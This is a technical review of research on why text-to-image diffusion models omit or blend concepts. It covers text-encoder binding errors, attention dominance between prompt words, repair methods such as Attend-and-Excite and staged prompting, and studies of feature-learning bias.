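Stable Diffusion's cross-attention uses the vectors of all the tokens, including separate ones for "cube" and "ball", so the image network receives more information than CLIP's summary vector provides. Stable Diffusion also never makes the comparison at which CLIP fails.

Clark and Jaini (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers*, compared how well Stable Diffusion and CLIP match colours to shapes. They added noise to an image, had the diffusion model remove it once with each of two captions, and counted the caption that gave the smaller error as the model's choice. On pictures of two shapes, where the wrong caption swapped their colours, Stable Diffusion 1.4 chose correctly 85% of the time and CLIP 54%. Stable Diffusion's text encoder comes from CLIP, so its token vectors must keep enough information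 about which colour belongs to which shape for another network to use it. The 15% of errors could come from the encoder, the image network or both.

### How one word's meaning gets into another

CLIP's text encoder uses causal attention, so each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. In "a green bag and a red apple", the vector for "apple" can therefore include some information from "green", but "red" comes too late to affect the vector for "bag".

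Feng, He and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this contamination in *Training-Free Structured Diffusion Guidance for Compositional Text-to-Image Synthesis* by swapping word vectors. They first had Stable Diffusion draw "a red apple". They then replaced the vectors for those words with the vectors for the same words in "a green bag and a red apple", and started from the same noise. The new apple had a large patch of solid green, although "a red apple" doesn't mention green. This is only one example, but it is easier to interpret than their other one, "a yellow apple and red bananas". Stable Diffusion tends to make those bananas yellow, which it might do anyway, since bananas usually are.

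Their repair, Structured Diffusion, encodes each noun phrase separately and puts the cleaner vectors into the encoded prompt. They tested it on 500 prompts of the form "a red apple and a yellow banana". The share of pictures with both objects rose from 34.5% to 38.0%, and the share that also had the right colours rose from 19.2% to 22.7%. So among pictures with both objects, the colours were right 56% of the time before the repair and 60% after. If contaminated word vectors were the main cause of wrong colours, cleaning them should have helped more.

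The gain may have been small partly because Feng and colleagues did not change the padding. Stable Diffusion extends every prompt to 77 tokens by repeating the marker that ends the text. These padding tokens have no meaning of their own, but because they come after the prompt, each one can draw on all of it. In one test, an image generated from only the padding vector nearest the prompt looked poor but had roughly the right layout and content.

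In *Magnet*, Zhuang, Hu and Gao (2024) tested the role of the padding with the prompt "blue apple". They replaced the vectors of the end marker and the padding with those from a prompt without the colour. The vectors for "blue" and "apple" still carried the colour, but Stable Diffusion drew a realistic apple that wasn't blue. For unusual combinations like this, the colour seems to depend heavily on the padding. With two objects, such as a bird and a car, the words "bird" and "car" influenced separate regions of the picture, but the padding tokens mixed the two. Zhuang and colleagues argue that this mixing causes colours to leak between objects. They support this with examples rather than a measured rate.

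They also found that an object's vector tends to favour some attributes over others, which they call attribute bias. They combined 60 objects with seven colours and compared the vectors with and without the colour word. For "sheep", adding "black" and adding "white" changed the vector by very different amounts. Objects with a natural colour, such as bananas, showed the strongest bias. The text vectors therefore contain a prior for yellow bananas before the image network adds its own.

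Since the padding can't easily be untangled, the repair in *Magnet* changes the vector $c$ of each object word instead:

$$\hat{c} = c + \alpha v^{+} - \beta v^{-}.$$

Here $v^{+}$ is the change the object's own colour makes to the vector, and $v^{-}$ is the change the other object's colour would make. The method estimates both by averaging over similar objects. For a blue banana, for example, it can use the effect of "blue" on other fruit. The strengths $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on how unusual the combination is.

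People checked the results on 240 two-object prompts, with ten pictures each:

| Method, on Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Requested objects present | Right colour, among the objects drawn |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 65.8% | 59.1% |
| Structured Diffusion (cleaner phrase vectors) | 64.0% | 63.9% |
| Attend-and-Excite (steers attention during denoising) | 84.6% | 66.2% |
| Magnet (shifted object vectors) | 68.6% | 74.0% |

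Changing the text vectors improved colours the most and did little for missing objects, while steering attention as the picture formed helped most with missing objects and did little for colours. This suggests that much of the leakage starts in the text encoder, whereas omission, which matters more for dominance, depends largely on what happens after encoding.

### How much a linear projection can repair

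In *Improving Compositional Attribute Binding in Text-to-Image Generative Models via Enhanced Text Embeddings*, Zarei, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the text encoder's contribution to failures from the image network's. They kept the image network of Stable Diffusion 1.4 fixed and adjusted only the text vectors for each prompt until they worked well with good pictures of that prompt. A vision-language model then scored how well new pictures matched the prompt, from 0 to 1. For prompts about colour, the score rose from 0.36 to 0.75, so the image network could evidently draw these scenes much better when given better vectors.

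That experiment doesn't prove that CLIP had lost the information. The vectors were adjusted using pictures of the right answer, so they may contain hints that no encoder could derive from the text. A more realistic repair is a fixed linear projection, which recomputes each token's vector from that token and its neighbours in the same way for every prompt. It raised the colour score from 0.38 to 0.54, closing about two fifths of the gap to the adjusted vectors' score. Like the matrix that repaired CLIP's matching, the projection can only rearrange information already in the encoder's output.

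The researchers chose the training pictures with the same automatic score they later used for evaluation, which may make the method look better than it is. Human judges also preferred the repaired pictures, though less decisively, choosing them 52% of the time and the originals 35% of the time.

Zarei and colleagues also checked the contamination that Structured Diffusion was meant to fix. In "a green bench and a red car", the token "car" should attend more to "red" than to "green". In about two thirds of such colour prompts, the object's token attended more to the wrong colour in the last layer of CLIP's encoder. But correcting the attention by hand improved the score by only about 3%, so the researchers rank this contamination as a minor cause.

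### Objects over attributes, and first over last

Contamination mixes concepts up. An encoder can also give one concept more weight than another, which is closer to dominance.

Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024), in *Two Effects, One Trigger*, measured whether models like CLIP favour objects over attributes. For images, they took the increase in similarity between two images' vectors when the images share an object, subtracted the increase when they share an attribute, and halved the result. If sharing an object adds 0.20 and sharing an attribute adds 0.06, the bias is 0.07. Most of the 98 models they studied had a positive score, which means a bias towards objects.

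The bias towards objects depends on how likely a caption is to mention something that is in the picture. A caption for a photo of a dog nearly always includes "dog", but may leave out that it is brown, wet and small. The image encoder doesn't receive the caption, so it matches images to captions best by encoding mainly the details that captions are likely to mention. Word frequency doesn't explain the bias, because attribute words are more common than object words in the captions of LAION-2B, a large training set. Schrodi and colleagues confirmed the role of captions by training five models on pictures of digits, using captions that always mentioned a different property for each model. Each model became biased towards its own property. Richer captions also reduced the bias towards objects.

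This finding is weaker evidence about image generation than it first appears. The bias was stronger in the image encoder, which Stable Diffusion doesn't use to read prompts. The models with less object bias weren't clearly better at recognising attributes. And a preference for objects can't explain the castle and coaster example, since both are objects.

Part of the prompt may be lost because the text encoder favours whatever comes first. Abbasi, Nazari and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP Under the Microscope*, wrote captions that listed four objects and checked which object's vector was closest to the caption's. In seven versions of CLIP and similar models, it was the first object 44% to 71% of the time and the fourth 4% to 14%. The effect was sometimes much weaker with real captions, where the figures for OpenAI's original CLIP were 35% for the first object and 22% for the fourth.

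A version of CLIP whose tokens draw on the whole caption also favoured the first object, so causal attention alone doesn't seem to explain the bias. Two encoders trained only on text slightly favoured the last object instead. Abbasi and colleagues therefore suspect that the bias comes from training on images. In their account, large objects influence the image vector more because they fill more of the picture. People tend to name these objects first, so the text encoder learns to give the first object more weight to match the image vector. *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026) reports that CLIP barely locates a person in a photo dominated by a plane or a bus, which fits the claim that large objects influence the image vector more.

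*CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) shows that position matters even when the order of the objects stays the same. Putting "This is a photo." one to five times in front of a caption made it harder for CLIP and three related models to find the right image, even though the captions were still well within the length limit.

Abbasi and colleagues report that the order of a prompt also affects how prominent objects are in Stable Diffusion's pictures. The castle comes first in "Neuschwanstein Castle coaster", so order may have contributed to its dominance. But the castle is also famous and large, and we can't separate these explanations using one prompt. A first step toward separating them would be to compare it with "a coaster showing Neuschwanstein Castle" over many seeds.

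### What changed with language models as encoders

A language model learns from text, where it often matters which adjective goes with which noun. Google used its language model T5 as the text encoder for Imagen in 2022, and several other image models later used it too. Zarei and colleagues found less misdirected attention in T5 than in CLIP. In the last layer of Llama 3, a newer language model, "car" drew more on the wrong colour than the right one in 1.5% of colour prompts, compared with 66% for CLIP. Llama 3 uses causal attention, as CLIP does, so reading from left to right doesn't by itself cause the mix-up.

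The pictures improved as well, but not only because of the encoder. DeepFloyd, an image model with a T5 encoder, scored 0.60 on the colour prompts, compared with 0.38 for Stable Diffusion 1.4, but a version of DeepFloyd with a smaller image network scored only 0.44. PixArt-α, which also uses T5, scored about 0.4, while SDXL reached 0.58 with CLIP encoders. Stable Diffusion 3, which combines CLIP encoders with T5, reached 0.82. The linear projection added only half a point out of 100 to its score, compared with 16 points for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

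Clark and Jaini give a more detailed picture of what T5 may have fixed. In their tests, guessing gives 50%:

| What the model has to match | Imagen (T5) | Stable Diffusion 1.4 (CLIP encoder) | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours and shapes of both objects | 100% | 85% | 54% |
| Sizes and shapes of both objects | 99% | 63% | 52% |
| Positions and shapes of both objects | 74% | 49% | 50% |
| Colour of one named shape | 73% | 59% | 53% |
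| Size of one named shape | 51% | 52% | 50% |
| Position of one named shape | 52% | 50% | 51% |

Imagen and Stable Diffusion also differ in size and training data, so the table doesn't isolate the encoder. It does show which problems remained without CLIP. Imagen was much weaker on left and right than on colour, and when the caption described only one of the two objects, it could not match size or position at all. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image was still weak on position in GenEval 2.

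One of Imagen's errors probably has little to do with the encoder. Given an image of a small yellow sphere and a large grey cube, Imagen often chose the caption "a gray sphere" over "a yellow sphere". Clark and Jaini suggest that when an image is still mostly noise, a caption that names the colour of the largest region helps the network remove that noise, even if it attaches the colour to the wrong shape. If they are right, the larger object would still have an advantage even if the encoder preserved every pairing of colour and shape.

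## How does one concept win while an image is being generated?

Fixing the text vectors mostly improves colours. Whether an object goes missing depends more on denoising, when the words of a prompt compete for attention in every patch of the picture. The early steps largely determine which words win, but attention explains only part of the result.

### How a small lead becomes a large share

A softmax sets the attention weights in each patch. It takes the exponential of each word's raw score, which measures how well the word's key matches the patch's query, and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. Suppose that in one patch "castle" scores 3, "coaster" 2 and "wooden" 1. The exponentials are 20.1, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 30.2, so the weights are 67%, 24% and 9%. If only the score for "castle" changes, rising to 4, the weights become 84%, 11% and 4%. "Coaster" loses more than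 half its weight even though its own score is the same. A word that scores one point higher than another always gets 2.7 times the weight, and a word that scores two points higher gets 7.4 times.

A concept's lead can also grow from one step to the next. The shares affect the noise estimate, which changes the picture, and the changed picture supplies the next queries. A patch that has begun to look like a stone wall will probably match "castle" better at the next step.

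### Why the early steps matter most

At each denoising step, a model's noise estimate implies a guess at the finished picture. *CAST* (2026) decoded these guesses for three newer models and used CLIP to measure how well each one matched the prompt. The match rose steeply and then levelled off after about 11% of the process in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 14% in Qwen-Image-2512 and 21% in FLUX.2-dev. By then the guesses already showed the main layout. CLIP is poor at checking which colour belongs to which object, so this result is about the scene as a whole. *Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) similarly reports that some activations inside the network reveal the object layout after about 20% of the steps.

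In *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, Baek, Lew and colleagues (2026) ran FLUX.1-dev on prompts with two objects and checked whether each object was present in the intermediate guesses. In the early steps, the result matched the final picture only 40.9% of the time, mainly because most objects weren't visible yet. In the middle steps, it matched 96.5% of the time, so few objects appeared or vanished after that.

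A concept that loses early therefore has little chance later, because walls and sky already fill the patches that a coaster would need, and the remaining steps mostly add detail. For example, Huberman and colleagues first had a model draw only a desert, then added a snowman to the prompt after a few steps. The snowman came out smaller the later they added it.

### DominanceBench

To study dominance, Jeong and Lee collected captions from LAION, the set of web images used to train Stable Diffusion. Each caption paired an artist, a landmark or a fictional character with an everyday object such as a mug, an umbrella or a tote bag. Their benchmark, DominanceBench, consists of 300 captions for which at least seven of ten pictures generated by Stable Diffusion 1.4 counted as dominance cases.

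The same prompts also produced dominance in other models. The share of prompts with an average dominance score above the threshold of 36 was 70.0% for Stable Diffusion 2.1, 85.3% for SDXL and 67.3% for PixArt. PixArt uses T5 instead of CLIP, so replacing CLIP doesn't by itself get rid of dominance.

The benchmark contains only prompts that had already failed on Stable Diffusion 1.4, so these figures are not failure rates for ordinary prompts. To test the effect of this selection, Jeong and Lee made another 300 prompts from the same names and objects without filtering them. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, 92.7% were still above the threshold, so almost any famous name could push a household object out of the image. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the share fell to 50.7%. All four models are old, so the results don't show how often a model like GPT-Image-2.5 would leave out the coaster.

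### Where the attention goes

Jeong and Lee measure how sharply attention concentrates on one word with a focus score. They average the attention weights in a layer over all patches and then compute

$$\text{focus} = \frac{\max_i a_i - \bar{a}_{\text{others}}}{H(a) / \log_2 N}.$$

The numerator is the most attended word's weight minus the average weight of the others. $H(a)$ is the entropy of the weights, which is highest when all $N$ words get equal attention. Dividing it by $\log_2 N$ makes prompts of different lengths comparable. The full formula also adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The shares of 67%, 24% and 9% from the example give a focus score of 0.66, and 84%, 11% and 4% give 1.60.

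The network in Stable Diffusion shrinks the picture to a coarse grid and then enlarges it again, and it has 16 cross-attention layers. At the first denoising step, DominanceBench prompts had higher focus scores than the comparison prompts in the coarse layers (5 to 10). In layers 8 to 10, the word for the dominant concept received the most attention in 253 of the 300 prompts (84%) on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and in 162 (54%) on version 2.1.

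The second figure depends heavily on which layers are used. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the dominant word came first in 72% of prompts when Jeong and Lee used layer 10 alone, but in only 26% when they used layers 5 and 6.

The suppressed word sometimes draws strong attention at first. For "The Colosseum Rome Italy Carry-all Pouch", "pouch" did so at the first step, but the area where it was the most attended word shrank over the next few steps, and the final picture had no pouch. Averaged over all the prompts, attention to the suppressed word fell from the earliest steps, while attention to the dominant word held steady or rose at first. The comparison isn't quite direct, because Jeong and Lee tracked each word in the layers where it drew the most attention at first, and those layers were different for the two words.

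### Switching off attention heads

Each cross-attention layer has several heads, which run the attention operation in parallel, each with its own queries and keys. Jeong and Lee switched off one head at a time by multiplying its raw scores by 0.00001. With all scores close to zero, the softmax gives every token about the same weight, so the head no longer distinguishes "castle" from "coaster".

The study compared dominance with memorisation, in which a model reproduces nearly the same training picture whenever it receives a particular prompt. It counted the prompts for which at least one attention head, in any layer, could be switched off on its own to solve the problem. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, this was true of 388 of 500 memorised prompts (77.6%) and 136 of 300 dominance prompts (45.3%). On Stable Diffusion 2.1, it was true of 36 of 300 dominance prompts (12.0%).

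Switching off two or three attention heads in the same layer reduced memorisation further but did little to reduce dominance. On Stable Diffusion 1.4 it mostly spoiled the images, and on Stable Diffusion 2.1 most images stayed the same.

For most dominance prompts, no single head is responsible, and Jeong and Lee conclude that many heads contribute. The results fit that conclusion, but they would also fit a cause that lies partly outside these heads, for instance in the text vectors. Jeong and Lee also chose the pairs and triplets of heads at random within a layer, so they may have missed combinations that matter.

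The gap between memorisation and dominance is harder to interpret, because the two had different standards for success. A memorised prompt passed if the new picture looked different and no longer resembled the training image, whatever else it contained. A dominance prompt passed if the picture changed and its dominance score fell below 36. The score can fall because the coaster appears or because the castle disappears, so some of the 45.3% may not be real repairs.

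### Why concentrated attention doesn't prove the cause

A sharp peak in attention is probably not enough to cause dominance, because it also appears in some prompts that work. Jeong and Lee tried to use the focus score as an early warning. With the best settings they found for Stable Diffusion 1.4, it flagged 65.3% of the DominanceBench prompts and 25.0% of the comparison prompts. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, it flagged 67.0% and 35.0%. The comparison prompts also describe common subjects instead of artists and landmarks, so part of the difference may come from famous names drawing attention whether or not they dominate.

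The peaks are also small. The warning threshold for Stable Diffusion 1.4 was a focus score of 0.006. Since the denominator of the score is essentially never above 1, a word at the threshold leads the average of the others by at most about 0.6 percentage points, compared with 50 in the three-word example. Chefer and colleagues observed that Stable Diffusion gives a lot of attention to the marker that starts the text. That leaves less for the words, which is likely one reason the peaks are small.

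Another reason for doubt is that the peaks are clearest in layers 8 to 10, but switching off heads helped mainly in layers 1 to 6. Earlier layers feed into later ones, so the peaks could be a result of something that happened in an earlier layer.

Attention to an object can also be a result of the object appearing in the image. Chang and colleagues repaired prompts by describing the missing object in more detail, for example by calling a donut "hollow-centered". The gap in attention between the objects shrank in 80.9% of the repairs that worked, but also in 29.0% of those that failed, so more even attention isn't sufficient. And once a donut is in the picture, its patches attend to "donut", which would shrink the gap even if attention had not caused the repair.

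Changing the attention directly is a better test. Jeong and Lee rescaled it during the early steps for all 300 prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with three seeds each. The average dominance score fell from 80.1 to 77.3 when they strengthened the suppressed word, to 78.7 when they weakened the dominant one, and to 74.8 when they did both. Attention therefore has some causal effect, but this rescaling leaves most of the dominance in place. Stronger rescaling might do more. The castle may also reach the image through the padding after the prompt, which Zhuang and colleagues found carries information about the prompt's content. Rescaling two words doesn't change that padding.

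### Attend-and-Excite: moving the picture toward the neglected word

Attend-and-Excite, from 2023, leaves the attention formula alone and changes the noisy picture instead. At each step in the first half of denoising, it takes the attention map of every object word on a 16 × 16 grid and blurs it slightly, so that one stray patch can't count as an object. It then finds the highest value $\max(A^s)$ for each word $s$ and computes a loss from the most neglected one:

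$$L = \max_s \left(1 - \max(A^s)\right), \qquad z' = z - \alpha \nabla_z L.$$

If the best patch for "castle" has a value of 0.9 and the best patch for "coaster" has 0.2, the loss is 0.8. The second formula shifts the noisy picture $z$ slightly to reduce the loss, so that some patch matches "coaster" better. At three points, the method repeats the shift until every object word reaches a minimum value, which is 0.05 at the first point, 0.5 at the second and 0.8 at the third.

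Chefer and colleagues asked 65 people to choose the best of four sets of pictures, each made by a different method. For prompts with two animals, 90.7% of the choices went to Attend-and-Excite and 2.3% to plain Stable Diffusion. For prompts with two coloured objects, the figures were 77.2% and 5.7%. In a later human check, Zhuang and colleagues confirmed a large effect on missing objects.

This is better evidence of causation than a correlation between attention and omission, because the missing objects appear when the method intervenes. But the method changes attention by changing the picture, so it doesn't isolate attention as the cause. The prompts also paired ordinary animals and objects, none of them famous like the castle.

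### What happens in newer models

The method's advantage has shrunk with newer models. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-K*, tested it on SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. These are automatic scores out of 100 for prompts about colours and for complex prompts:

| Method | SDXL, colours | SDXL, complex | SD 3.5, colours | SD 3.5, complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 58.5 | 32.3 | 79.4 | 30.5 |
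| Attend-and-Excite | 64.0 | 34.0 | 79.6 | 31.2 |
| Delta-K | 63.7 | 35.3 | 81.3 | 34.1 |

In Stable Diffusion 3.5, attention still predicts failure early. If we pick one concept that will go missing and one that will appear, attention at the second denoising step ranks them correctly about 78% of the time. But attention to missing concepts is patchy as well as weak, and repeating the missing word in the prompt helps little. Wang, Shen and colleagues suggest the developing picture doesn't reliably match the word's key. If so, amplifying the existing attention would only amplify a bad match.

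Delta-K tries to restore missing concepts by changing the keys. It first generates a quick draft image, and a vision-language model lists what is missing. Delta-K then encodes the prompt with and without the missing words and adds the difference to the keys during the first ten steps. The gains are modest but larger than those of Attend-and-Excite on Stable Diffusion 3.5, which fits the explanation but doesn't prove it.

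Baek and colleagues found another place to intervene. With joint attention, information also flows from the picture back to the text, so the vector for "book" changes as a book takes shape. They trained simple classifiers on the keys of the object words in FLUX.1-dev, and the best one predicted with 91.0% accuracy whether the object would appear in the final picture. At the start of denoising, the keys of all the words signal "missing". This signal fades for an object as it becomes visible.

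The researchers then strengthened the "missing" signal during the early steps. The score rose from 0.81 to 0.92 on two-object prompts and from 0.18 to 0.40 on six-object prompts, which suggests that the signal is not just a by-product. Since the signal came from two-object prompts, the gain with six objects is unlikely to be a quirk of the examples used to find it. The network apparently uses the signal to add what is missing, but often not strongly enough.

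### Changing the prompt partway through

Huberman and colleagues test the importance of the early steps more directly by changing only the text. They use contextually contradictory prompts, such as "a woman writing with a dart". Both "writing" and "dart" attend to the tool in her hand, but "writing" has the stronger attention there, and the model draws her with a pen instead of a dart.

Their method, Stage-Aware Prompting, has GPT-4o split the prompt into as many as three substitute prompts, each for a range of denoising steps. For a lion doing a handstand, the 50 steps go like this:

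- Steps 1 to 4 use "A man is doing a handstand in the park".
- Steps 5 and 6 put the man in a lion costume.
- Steps 7 to 50 ask for the lion.

People do handstands in training pictures and lions rarely do, so the man sets the pose. The lion is then drawn onto a body that is already upside down.

GPT-4o also rated the results on a scale from 20 to 100. On 100 especially hard prompts, FLUX's average rose from 44.3 to 62.1, and Stable Diffusion 3's rose from 55.7 to 64.4. In a study, 61 people judged the new picture closer to the prompt than FLUX's in 81% of comparisons, and closer than Stable Diffusion 3's in 70%.

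Rewriting alone doesn't seem to explain the gain. When GPT-4o planned the stages without worked examples, the score for FLUX reached only 48.0. The timing of the switches also matters, though it doesn't have to be exact. Moving them by up to one step made almost no difference (62.1), but moving them by up to two lowered the score to 58.5.

The lion also shows that a concept that loses early can still appear in the final image. The word "lion" was absent for the first four steps, but the lion still appeared because the image already contained a body of a suitable shape. A concept seems to need a place and a rough shape early on. Starting with a prompt for a round, patterned coaster might therefore hold a place for the coaster in the castle picture until the full prompt takes over. The method can't fix things that the image model is bad at anyway, such as exact counts and unusual orientations.

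### CoBind: different corrections at different stages

*CoBind*, released in July 2026, combines the idea of stages with the kind of correction used in Attend-and-Excite. *CoBind* first turns the prompt into a graph. For "a red cube to the left of a blue sphere", the graph links "red" to the cube, "blue" to the sphere, and the two objects to each other by "left of". The method then shifts the noisy picture with different losses as denoising proceeds:

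- In roughly the first 30% of the process, the losses ask for a solid area of attention for each object and for the right relative positions. If the centre of the cube's attention lies to the right of the sphere's, the loss is high.
- From about 30% to 70%, they tie attributes to objects. The method measures how much of the attention to "red" falls on the cube and how much on the sphere, and pushes it toward the cube.
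- In the last 30%, the method makes no corrections, so the model can finish the details undisturbed.

Each correction for positions and attributes also weakens once its requirement is nearly met, to avoid distorting a picture that is already right.

The design follows well from the evidence on early layout, but the paper has no usable results yet. Although it includes tables of scores, it also says that the exact improvements "will be added after the experiments are completed", so the scores can't be treated as measured gains.

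All of these methods try to prevent an error before the layout is settled, but it is also possible to go back and correct one. *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to inspect the intermediate guesses. If something is missing, the method adds noise back to the picture and repeats the step with a prompt that stresses the missing part.

### When sound overrides the text

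In models that generate video and sound together, a typical association can win in one more way. In *The Attention Triangle in Audio-Video Models*, Polaczek, Kraicer and colleagues (2026) studied LTX-2, an open model in which text, video and audio exchange information through attention. In one prompt, they described a parrot on a pirate's shoulder and specified that only the parrot speaks. In the resulting video, the pirate speaks and takes on some of the parrot's features.

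The prompt affects the video both directly and through the sound. The researchers argue that the model has learned to connect speech with human figures, so the audio pushes it to show the pirate speaking even though the prompt assigns the speech to the parrot. The video also affects the sound. For example, a child in the video may not get the deep adult voice that the prompt specifies.

They tested this in two ways. First, they compared LTX-2 with its silent version, which has nearly the same video network. The silent version did not make these mistakes in the examples they compared. Second, they corrected the links separately by changing the raw attention scores before the softmax. For links between sound and picture, they subtracted up to 10 points from the score of a mismatched pair, such as speech and pirate. Subtracting the full 10 points multiplies the pair's weight by about 0.00005.

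Correcting only the links from the text restored the pirate's appearance, but he still spoke. Correcting only the link between sound and picture gave the speech to the parrot, but left the pirate with parrot-like features. Correcting all the links fixed both problems. This is good evidence that the link between sound and picture contributes to the failure, at least in LTX-2.

The size of the improvement is less clear. On 100 prompts with four videos each, an automatic judge estimated the probability that only the intended character made the sound, leaving out cases with no identifiable source. The average rose only from 0.12 to 0.13. People saw a much bigger difference. Excluding ties, they preferred the fully corrected video to an alternative 79.2% of the time when judging which had the right source of the sound. The alternatives included partly corrected videos as well as the original model's.

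Polaczek and colleagues selected and refined their prompts because they made the model fail, so the results don't show how common the problem is.

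## Why do models learn some attributes more strongly than others?

How well a word does in the competition for attention depends partly on what the model learned about it in training. It is tempting to explain a dominant concept by saying that it is common in the training data, but that can refer to several different properties:

- Frequency is how often a concept occurs. In the 31 million captions behind *Imbalance in Balance* (2025), a paper on rebalancing training, "man" occurs about 1.8 million times and "greenfinch" 24 times.
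- Co-occurrence is what a concept occurs with. Iced coke usually appears in a glass and hardly ever in a tea cup.
- Variety is how much a concept's examples differ. Photographs of Neuschwanstein Castle all show the same building, whereas coasters come in any colour, material and pattern.
- Ease of learning is how simply a network can extract a feature from its input. One pixel of a red triangle gives away its colour but not its shape.

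These properties tend to go together. For instance, a rare concept also appears alongside few other concepts. Separating their effects requires experiments that change one property at a time. The most controlled of these experiments study ease of learning, but they used small networks that classify inputs rather than generate images, so their results apply to image models only by analogy.

### An easy feature can beat a more reliable one

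Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained five-layer networks to predict the labels of strings of 32 zeros and ones. Two features of each string helped to predict its label. A single layer could extract the easy feature, but the hard one relied on XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1, so neither input is informative alone.

The researchers kept the hard feature matching the label 90% of the time and varied how often the easy one matched it, from 50% to 100%. They then tested which feature each network relied on, using strings in which one of the two no longer predicted the label. The networks already preferred the easy feature when it matched the label only 80% of the time, although the hard feature alone would have given more right answers.

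The same happened with pictures of coloured, textured shapes. When colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, the networks learned mainly colour, and when shape and texture did, they learned mainly shape. Hermann and Lampinen could have predicted this before training, because a simple classifier given an untrained network's activations identified colour best, then shape, then texture. Training sometimes made the less strongly learned feature harder to recover, even though it predicted the label perfectly.

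### Availability and predictivity

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) generalized this in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. A feature's predictivity is the probability that it matches the label, and its availability is how easily the network can extract it. The researchers controlled availability mainly by making the feature's signal larger or smaller.

In one experiment, each picture contained a circle and a square whose colours predicted the label. When the researchers made the circle larger, a standard image classifier relied on it more than a statistically ideal classifier did, even when the square predicted the label better.

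They also derived a rule for a very wide network with one hidden layer. If feature $i$ has availability $a_i$, and $\mu_i$ is a number that grows with its predictivity, the network is more sensitive to feature 1 when

$$a_1 \mu_1 > a_2 \mu_2.$$

A predictivity of 90% corresponds to $\mu = 1.28$ and one of 80% to $\mu = 0.84$. The network should therefore rely more on the less reliable feature once that feature is about 1.5 times as available. The derivation uses several approximations, so this ratio is only a rough estimate. The result applies to networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. Purely linear networks have no such bias.

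The effect also appeared in photographs. Classifiers trained to recognise types of bird relied on the background more than its predictivity justified. They did better on birds against misleading backgrounds when Hermann and colleagues shrank the background or removed its colour.

If image generators have a similar bias, a castle that fills the picture has an advantage over a coaster in one corner. An example would be Clark and Jaini's explanation for Imagen's errors, that the colour of the largest region helps most with removing noise.

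### Strong and weak representations

A network can also learn two features equally well and still represent one much more strongly. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to report both an easy feature (the value of one input) and a hard one (whether the sum of four inputs is odd). The networks got both right on new examples. The researchers then measured how much of the variation in the last hidden layer each feature explained. In one such network, the easy feature explained over 50% and the hard one around 5%, according to a follow-up paper, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025).

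Part of the reason is that networks learn easy features earlier. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature stayed ahead. Frequency also had an effect. A feature present in half of the examples took up more of the representation than an equally difficult one present in a tenth, again with perfect accuracy on both.

This could affect which part of a prompt dominates, because a weakly represented feature is easier to overwrite. Flipping the network's output for the hard feature took a much smaller change to the hidden layer than flipping it for the easy one. But the bias isn't universal. ResNets, a family of image classifiers, represented shape most strongly even though they learned it slowest.

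Later work has qualified the theory in other ways. In a well-known test from 2020, each input joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle, and networks seemed to ignore the photograph. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits the task and reports that networks generally do learn features of the photographs, which can be seen by isolating the networks' strongest internal components. A network may therefore contain a feature that has no effect on its output.

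Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, argue that the preference for easy features depends on the amount of data. They treat learning as compression, with a total cost of

$$\text{bits to describe the rule} + N \times \text{extra bits per example},$$

where $N$ is the number of examples. Suppose a crude rule takes 100 bits to describe and wastes 0.5 bits per example, while a better rule takes 1,000 bits and wastes 0.1. The crude rule is cheaper up to 2,250 examples, and the better one after that. In tests with coloured digits, the features that networks relied on changed with the amount of data much as the theory predicts.

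On this account, frequency and ease of learning interact. With 24 greenfinches in the training data, it may be easier for a model to learn "draw a small bird" than to learn the greenfinch's markings. *Position* (2026), a paper on the science of training, raises the more radical possibility that networks only favour patterns that occur disproportionately often, and that simple patterns happen to be common in nature. The experiments with artificial features count against this as a complete explanation, because they kept frequency equal and networks still favoured the easy feature.

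### The tea cup of iced coke

In the main study of co-occurrence in image generation, Zhao and colleagues examine prompts for a tea cup of iced coke, which produce images of a glass instead of a tea cup. They call this latent concept misalignment because the glass is a hidden third concept associated with the coke.

The researchers began with 50 difficult pairs of concepts picked out from web captions and Midjourney prompts. They used GPT-3.5 to extend the list to 499 pairs, all of which failed when the prompt named only the two concepts. With fuller prompts, 272 pairs still never worked. The researchers attributed 173 of these failures to a hidden third concept and the rest to the two named concepts interfering with each other. Many of these 173 pairs combine a food or drink with an unusual container, or an animal with an unusual place, such as a crocodile in front of Neuschwanstein.

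Their fix, tested on SDXL, resembles Stage-Aware Prompting. The model receives only the concept that tends to get lost, such as the tea cup, for the first denoising steps, and then the whole prompt. An automatic score is used to adjust when the switch happens. Human judges found at least one correct picture for over half of the 173 pairs. Some of that gain could be luck, since the researchers had selected pairs for which every earlier picture was wrong. But Attend-and-Excite could have benefited from the same luck, and it made little difference.

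DALL·E 3 did about as well as the repair, without staged prompts. Its training used unusually detailed captions, which may have helped. If a caption mentions both the coke and the glass, the model is less likely to learn the glass as part of what "coke" means. DALL·E 3 differs from SDXL in other ways too, so this is only a plausible explanation. In July 2024, DALL·E 3 still failed on the tea cup unless GPT-4 elaborated the prompt.

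The study shows that such failures exist and persist, but it didn't vary how often coke appears with a glass, so it can't prove that co-occurrence causes them. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) offers some indirect support for that explanation, reporting that image models closely reproduce the overall pattern of which concepts appear together in natural images.

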